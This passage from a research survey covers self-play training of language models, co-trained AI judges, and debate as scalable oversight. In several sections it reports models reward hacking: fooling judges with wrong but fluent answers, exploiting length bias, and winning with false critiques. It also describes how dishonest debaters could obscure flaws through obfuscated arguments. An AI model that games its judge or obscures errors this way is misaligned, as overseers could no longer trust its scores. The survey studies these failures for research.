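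Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model from Meta this way. It gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. A copy trained on the same projects, but with problem descriptions and tests supplied by people, scored lower throughout training. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, and the self-play model had never practised on such descriptions, so its gains are unlikely to come just from familiarity with the format.

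When the instructions asked only for a bug, the model tended to change one line, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned little from fixing it. Asking the model to delete large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes to the project worked best. A model that trained only on repairing bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that kept creating new ones.

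The model had to find the tests itself, but they came from the original projects, so human programmers' work still supplied both the material and the standard for judging repairs.

### Questions from documents the solver cannot see

Real software helps only with programming. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) brings in outside information through documents. Its challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is taken from the passage. The solver, which is the same model in another role, receives only the question. The challenger therefore has information that the solver may lack, which is impossible when both rely only on what the model learned in training.

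In one example, the passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem from the same passage about an imaginary planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to find the distance to the star, which it could do by comparing proportions, without having memorised the passage.

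Liu and colleagues also reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero under matching conditions. The average scores over eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

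Removing the documents tests their value more directly. In this comparison, the 4B model started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. Practice without documents therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with them.

A label based on a document can still be wrong, because the challenger may misread the passage or the passage itself may contain an error. But the solver cannot make a wrong answer count as right by repeating it, as it can under a majority vote.

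### How hard the problems should be

The four systems reward different levels of difficulty. In SPICE, the reward follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when half the solver's answers are right. The bug-planting model earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the share of successful repairs, with a penalty of 0.8 if all or none succeed. In R-Zero, an answer counts as right if it matches the majority. The challenger's rewards for eight attempts, before any penalty for repetition, are as follows.

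| Right answers out of 8 | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.58 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues tried three of these rewards in SPICE. The average score was 44.9 with their own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. These results support rewarding problems that the solver gets right about half the time.

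Tuning the difficulty helped less in other experiments. Wei and colleagues replaced their reward with one that checked only whether a bug was valid, and the results barely changed. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug suitably hard. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the challenger altogether, the average score of their ordinary 7B model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. In R-Zero, by contrast, training the challenger added 3.7 points to the 4B model's score in the first round.

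A split among the solver's answers can also be misleading, because an ambiguous question may divide them as evenly as a good one. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), models learn to use tools to answer questions about images. The paper similarly criticises R-Zero's reward for measuring how confused the solver is but not whether a problem calls for a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the solver and also rewards the challenger when those variants disagree.

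### Old problems in new words

Besides bad labels, R-Zero may also stall because its new problems repeat old ones in different words. For example, one problem might describe a farmer who has ten animals, all chickens or rabbits, with 28 legs between them. Another might describe a car park that holds ten vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, with 28 wheels between them. The two problems share few words, but anyone who can solve one can solve the other.

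R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses such pairs because it compares wording. It also compares problems only within the current batch, so the challenger can repeat an old problem in a later round without penalty. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare each new R-Zero problem with the three most similar earlier ones. GPT-4o judged 71% of the new problems to be repeats at first and 84% by the end of training. The penalty fell over the same period, so by R-Zero's own measure the problems were becoming more varied.

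In a five-round run of R-Zero, the 4B model's mathematics score peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, almost back to its starting score. The 8B model ended at 53.1, about four points above where it started.

R-Diverse changes how the system measures repetition. Another language model first turns each problem into a short Python function with generic names such as x and y, so that chickens and cars disappear. A further program converts the function into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists to see how closely two solution methods resemble each other. It stores the lists from earlier rounds and reduces the challenger's reward by

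$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[m - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[a - 0.25]_+$$

Here $m$ is the new problem's similarity to its closest match in the store, $a$ is its average similarity to everything there, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A problem with $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.35$ loses 0.25. The first term discourages copying a particular old problem, and the second discourages writing problems that resemble the store as a whole. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training material, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

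With these changes, the 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.59, while the 8B model reached 56.46. GPT-4o estimated that 53% of the new problems still resembled old ones, down from 59%. Without both the penalty based on past rounds and the replay of old problems, the 4B model reached 49.62. With those two but without the comparison of solution methods, it reached 50.50.

R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels, so its steady progress suggests that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. Repetition and wrong labels may also reinforce each other, since a challenger that keeps setting one type of problem gives the solver more practice at whatever mistake it makes on that type. It is unclear how long the remedy keeps working beyond five rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) compares R-Diverse with OCNR, a later method that trains a detector to recognise the kinds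 of question the solver has already practised on and rewards the challenger for writing other kinds.

### What "zero data" means

R-Zero and Absolute Zero both have "zero data" in their titles. One of R-Zero's creators told VentureBeat that this kind of training could surpass human abilities because it is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data".

The phrase is accurate if it means that nobody supplied practice problems or answers. But both systems start from language models already trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people. The challenger can write a problem about probability because its base model was trained on text about probability. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, began with random play and the rules of Go. Wei and colleagues make a similar point using the example of a person who has only a Python interpreter.

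People also supplied the checks that showed when R-Zero went wrong. Because the solver's rewards measure only agreement, Huang and colleagues had to use GPT-4o and benchmarks with known answers to detect the decline. A developer without such checks would not know to stop after the third round.

Human labels were still useful after R-Zero's models had trained on self-made problems. Huang and colleagues trained the models further on human-labelled mathematics problems. At best, the 4B model scored 2.35 points higher than a copy trained only on the labelled problems, and the 8B model scored 3.69 points higher. On this evidence, self-made problems work well as preparation for human ones, which is a more modest use than replacing them.

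As with SPIRAL, the benchmark gains may come from new abilities or from fuller use of existing ones. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Given 32 independent attempts, it would solve the problem at least once about 97% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its score on a single attempt rises sharply, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Most of the scores above come from one answer per problem, and those for some mathematics contests are averages over 32 answers. Neither measure can distinguish new ability from greater reliability. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the base model never does.

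## Training the judge together with the model it judges

A judge model usually grades outputs such as resignation letters and travel plans, because neither a majority vote nor a Python interpreter can. Several research groups have tried to improve the judge while training the model it grades.

### A model that marks its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model as both solver and judge. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A copy of the model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

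Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, with a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times and averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and the model trained to prefer the best one.

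The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the reference copy.

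| | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The model improved at both answering and judging, although it received no new marking examples after the start. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved because it had become better at following instructions in general. They also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written each answer, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning.

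The growth in length is a warning sign. If the model slightly overrates long answers when it acts as judge, longer answers win more of the pairs, the next version writes longer answers, and a judge with the same bias marks them again. Nothing in the loop corrects the bias. The ranking test might not reveal it, because it used answers written by people, whereas in training the judge marked the model's own answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking had occurred and expected the gains to level off eventually.

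### Why a fixed judge sets a ceiling

Other systems keep the judge separate and unchanged. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small Llama model both write requests, as the challenger, and answer them, as the solver. A fixed reward model, Skywork, scored the answers, and the challenger received a higher reward when the solver's average score was lower. After 1,000 steps, the challenger was asking for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, a hard request that is not obviously useful.

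This training worked about as well as reinforcement learning on a collection of existing requests. The self-play model won 40.6% of its comparisons with the original model, and the model trained on existing requests won 40.9%. The original model would win a third of comparisons with itself, since it wins, ties and loses equally often. When Kuba and colleagues continued from the model trained on existing requests, self-play raised its win rate to 43.1%. But with an older reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. To keep the game sensible, the researchers added a second score, for which a frozen copy of the original model rated the quality of both the request and the answer.

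Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, replaced scores with contests. Their 7-billion-weight model answers a request, and a fixed judge, Qwen3-14B, compares the answer with one from an opponent. A win earns 1 and a loss 0. The system draws each opponent from a pool of three fixed models, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|R - R_k|}{T}\right)$$

where $R$ is the model's current Elo rating, $R_k$ is the opponent's, and $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours close matches. The model starts at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 200$, it meets the weakest opponent about 79% of the time at first, and stronger ones more often as its own rating rises.

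An answer automatically loses if it is more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. Even so, length seems to explain much of the improvement. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests, rose from 33.4% to 51.2%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their judge on 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. When two pieces were one point apart, the judge picked the better one 55.1% of the time, barely better than chance. When it scored pieces one at a time, its scores had almost no relation to the experts' ratings.

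A judge like this stops being useful once the solver's answers are all good enough that it cannot tell them apart, because they get the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In practice the scores will rarely be exactly equal, which can be worse. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four answers with scores of 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.92 have advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. A meaningless difference of 0.01 therefore affects training as much as the difference between failure and success.

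*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If the judge can no longer detect differences in quality, scores differ only because of bias and noise, and training pushes the model toward answers the bias favors. The ceiling and reward hacking are therefore closely related.

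### How J-Zero trains three models

*J-Zero* tries to raise this ceiling by training the judge too. Researchers at Google DeepMind and KAIST, a South Korean university, published it in August 2026. The challenger and solver start from the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion weights. The judge starts as an 8-billion-weight version of Skywork, the family of reward models that Kuba and colleagues used. Each iteration trains the three models in turn.

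**Challenger.** It writes requests of the kind a real user might make, most of them outside mathematics. The solver answers each one several times, and the judge scores every answer between 0 and 1. If the average score is $\bar r$, the challenger's reward is

$$r_C = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \bar r - \lambda\frac{|C|}{N}\right)$$

The last term is R-Zero's repetition penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $|C|/N$ is the share of the batch in this request's group. With $\lambda = 1$, a request on which the solver averages 0.7 gets a reward of 0.2 if its group makes up a tenth of the batch. A badly formatted request gets −1, minus the same penalty.

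**Solver.** The challenger stops learning and writes a larger set of requests. The system keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most, because the solver has shown that it can do better on them than it usually does. It doesn't select requests by low score, since a low-scoring request may be impossible. The solver then trains with GRPO, using the judge's score as its reward.

**Judge.** It trains on pairs of answers to the same request, without seeing any human verdict. If it chose the better answers itself, as in self-rewarding models, its biases could feed back. J-Zero instead assumes which answer is better from how the models produced it. Half the pairs are of each of these kinds:

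- *Role-asymmetry pairs* put the solver's answer above the challenger's answer to the same request. The solver has trained to answer well, whereas the challenger has trained only to write difficult requests.
- *Subtask-amplification pairs* compare two ways of using the solver. The challenger splits a request into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. J-Zero ranks this combined answer above the one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

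For example, one request was to plan a week in Paris for a family with two children. The challenger divided it into transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the finished plan.

If $J(x, y)$ is the judge's score before conversion to the 0–1 scale, $y^+$ the answer assumed to be better and $y^-$ the other, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

The loss again follows the Bradley-Terry formula. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the better answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Role-asymmetry pairs teach the judge to recognise answers below the solver's current standard. Subtask-amplification pairs are meant to give it examples of answers above that standard, so that it can reward such answers when the solver starts to produce them unaided.

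### What J-Zero gained

The developers compared J-Zero with two systems that have no trained judge: R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, and *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In G-Zero, a proposer writes questions with hints and gets a higher reward when a hint makes the solver less likely to repeat its unaided answer. The solver then trains to prefer the answers it writes with the hint to those it writes without it. Like J-Zero, G-Zero assumes which of two answers is better from how they were produced, but it uses the pairs to train the solver directly.

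The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers, seven of them in mathematics, and three with open-ended tasks.

| Starting model and type of task | Before | G-Zero | R-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, checkable | 44.91 | 47.41 | 49.64 | 54.38 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended | 9.58 | 10.89 | 12.66 | 20.81 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, checkable | 50.67 | 53.07 | 54.99 | 58.55 |
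| Qwen3-8B-Base, open-ended | 13.23 | 15.31 | 15.54 | 23.41 |

The abstract of *J-Zero* reports gains of 4.2 points on checkable tasks and 8.0 on open-ended ones. These are its average leads over R-Zero, the stronger of the two rivals. The 4B model also kept improving with J-Zero through all ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. With a small Llama model already trained to follow instructions, J-Zero gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

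To isolate the effect of training the judge, the developers ran J-Zero again with a frozen judge and repeated the comparison with a smaller judge. The solver was the 4B model each time.

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, trained | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, trained | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the frozen 8B judge, the solver did almost as well as with the trained one for the first three iterations. Its progress then levelled off, and it ended 1.66 points behind on checkable tasks and 4.44 behind on open-ended ones. Removing the pairs from subtask amplification lowered the overall average by 1.64 points, and removing those from role asymmetry lowered it by 0.97.

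The developers conclude that the solver had reached the frozen judge's ceiling. But if a judge's ability set the ceiling, the solver should have scored lower with the frozen 3B judge than with the frozen 8B judge, and on open-ended tasks it scored 3.2 points higher. The solver may instead have learned to exploit a frozen judge's biases, which would be harder if the judge kept changing. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

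### Where J-Zero's judge gets its standards

J-Zero's judge had already trained on preference data before the first iteration, although J-Zero's full title ends with "from Zero Data". The title of the paper that introduced the Skywork model describes this data as the product of "human-AI synergy". The judge was also already good before J-Zero's training, when it picked the better answer 92.6% of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 94.0% afterwards.

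Much of J-Zero's improvement came from this ready-made judge. With the judge frozen, the 4B model still made about 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. This version also beat R-Zero on both, although R-Zero had no reward model to learn from. Comparing J-Zero with its frozen-judge version therefore measures the effect of co-evolution better than comparing it with R-Zero.

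The assumed order of the answers can also be wrong. The developers had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, choose the better answer in each training pair. In the first iteration, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role-asymmetry labels but only 21.1% of the subtask-amplification labels. A weak solver gave poor answers to the subtasks, and combining them produced a worse answer than a single attempt. Each kind supplied half the pairs, so by this measure only about 55% of the labels the judge learned from were right, little better than chance.

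The combined answers became more reliable as the solver improved. Opus 4.8 preferred them more than half the time from the fourth iteration, and later about 70% to 80%. Meanwhile, agreement with the role-asymmetry labels fell to about 66%, probably because the requests had become too hard for either model to answer well. The trained judge began to outperform the frozen one at about the time the combined answers became more reliable, which fits the developers' view that these pairs matter most.

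A judge trained on correct labels can still learn to rely on the wrong features. A combined answer may have more sections or a more even structure than one written in a single attempt, and the judge could reduce its loss by detecting those differences. Results on RM-Bench provide some evidence against this. In the benchmark's hardest pairs, the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, and the judge's accuracy on them rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

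Language models also graded the open-ended benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B judged AlpacaEval and part of Arena-Hard, while Google's gemma-4-31B-it judged the creative writing. The developers report no human ratings. About two thirds of the 4B model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where its length-corrected win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%.

Using different judges for training and testing helps, but it is not a complete safeguard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against some judges learned to write answers that also misled other judges, and so scored well on Arena-Hard. J-Zero's results in mathematics are more convincing because those problems have known answers, so a model cannot raise its score just by producing answers that a judge rates highly. The 4B model's average in mathematics rose from 44.3 to 51.2.

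### When the judge's scores rise and quality does not

Problems with known answers can also reveal when a solver has learned to fool its judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a solver with 1.5 billion weights, tested on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps.

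| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |

In the first row, the solver and judge are the same size and come from the same model family. By the end of training, the judge accepted nearly everything, while the solver got fewer problems right than before. When Wang rewarded the same solver for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the training recipe itself could improve the solver.

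Even the 7B judge accepted some fluently written solutions that were wrong. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The Llama judge did nearly as badly as the smallest Qwen judge, so a solver can fool a judge from another model family. In general, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less. This supports J-Zero's aim of improving the judge, though Wang's judges were all frozen.

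A judge's scores can diverge from the quality of the work even when no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave one model separate instructions for acting as author and judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then the author rewrote it, and this cycle was repeated five times. Three people then rated each version, using the same marking guide as the judge but without seeing the other versions.

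When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to the human raters' scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. GPT-4 also gave scores that were too high, but the human raters agreed that its essays improved in later rounds.

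Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model, but their control shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores also depended on how much of the exchange each role could see. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, although a modest difference would be hard to detect with 23 essays in each group.

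## Debate and proof-checking between models

When no available judge knows as much as the model in training, a developer can have a second model look for the first model's mistakes. The judge can then check a specific objection instead of the whole answer.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks as the winner the agent that said the most true and useful things, and the other agent loses. Both agents learn through self-play. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use an agent's opening answer.

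Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent can change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument, rather than compare every destination in the world.

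The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An agent defending a false answer has to support every point, while its opponent needs to find only one that fails. If the claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" also compares debate with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In this comparison, a program that can do only fairly quick calculations replaces the human judge. By itself, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If an agent shows it a solution to check, it can also handle the class NP, where solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as with a large sudoku. If two perfect players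 debate in front of it, it can handle PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The correct figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she got wrong, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After about seven splits, she is left defending a false claim about a single number, for example that 91 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing 91 by 7. A range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits.

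This argument assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In their one small experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

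Language models later made debates in ordinary English possible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers, one for each model to defend. The debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The judge could not read the story, but a program showed which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

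The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half the time. They also tested judges who had no help.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge's verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. In debate, persuasive skill apparently helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

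The quotation checker was essential because without it, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine collections, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On most tests where only the debaters could read a text, the judge did better with debate than alone, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a judge weaker than the debaters little or not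 at all. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse on the text-only questions after hearing a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A consultant, arguing alone, convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. In training, a judge that approves a model's own wrong choices will reinforce them.

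*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some newer support for the claim about lying. It found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed, which favours the truth only when those beliefs are correct.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both sides. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

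Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The debate group could have reached 50% by guessing between the two possible answers, so the benefit is smaller than the 16-point rise suggests. The accuracy of weighted votes among several people who had seen the same debate rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose by about eight points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

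The results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of identical models, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. Good results with human judges are therefore weak evidence that debate will work in a fully automated training loop.

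### Training models to win debates

Most of these experiments used existing models without further training, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to debate stories that the judge could not read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. They then used a variant of DPO to train it towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and the debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers.

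Training the model to debate made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate when it read the model's debates. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debater also quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, which gave the judge more evidence to check.

Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time when the two sides wrote their speeches without seeing each other's arguments. Single-round debates worked as well as two-round debates. The judge mostly benefited from having a case for each answer, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether lies are easy to expose.

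In the studies so far, researchers assigned the answers that debaters had to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict is the reward. The model writes a solution as Alice and argues as Bob that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

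The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point difference is small, but training with a critic was also more stable. Without Bob, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This is useful when, as with R-Zero, nothing in the loop shows when to stop training. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to the critique made up for this.

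The critiques needed a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of reward hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

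*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For the same gap in Elo rating, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success became less likely in all four games as the stronger system improved relative to the weaker one.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half contained the false count, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it had come up naturally in debate experiments.

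For example, let $x$ be the product of two very large prime numbers. A quick test can show that $x$ is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$ into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which one without finding the factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that has no factors, and Alice will win. The judge could also run the quick test here, but many arguments have no such shortcut.

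*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the side arguing for the correct answer expects a higher payoff even with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining every part of the code in advance.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game, in which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

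1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks the chosen claim into still smaller ones, and the game continues.
5. In the last round, a human judges a claim that is small enough to check, and the game compares the verdict with Bob's estimate.

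In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, and someone can check that range immediately. Nine times in ten the range contains no factor and she gains 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and she can do no better because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

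Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that work about this well against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. The proof requires each claim to have only a few parts, because the limit on Bob's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number.

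Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Then $\rho$ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. By contrast, a proof of 100 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion completely uncertain.

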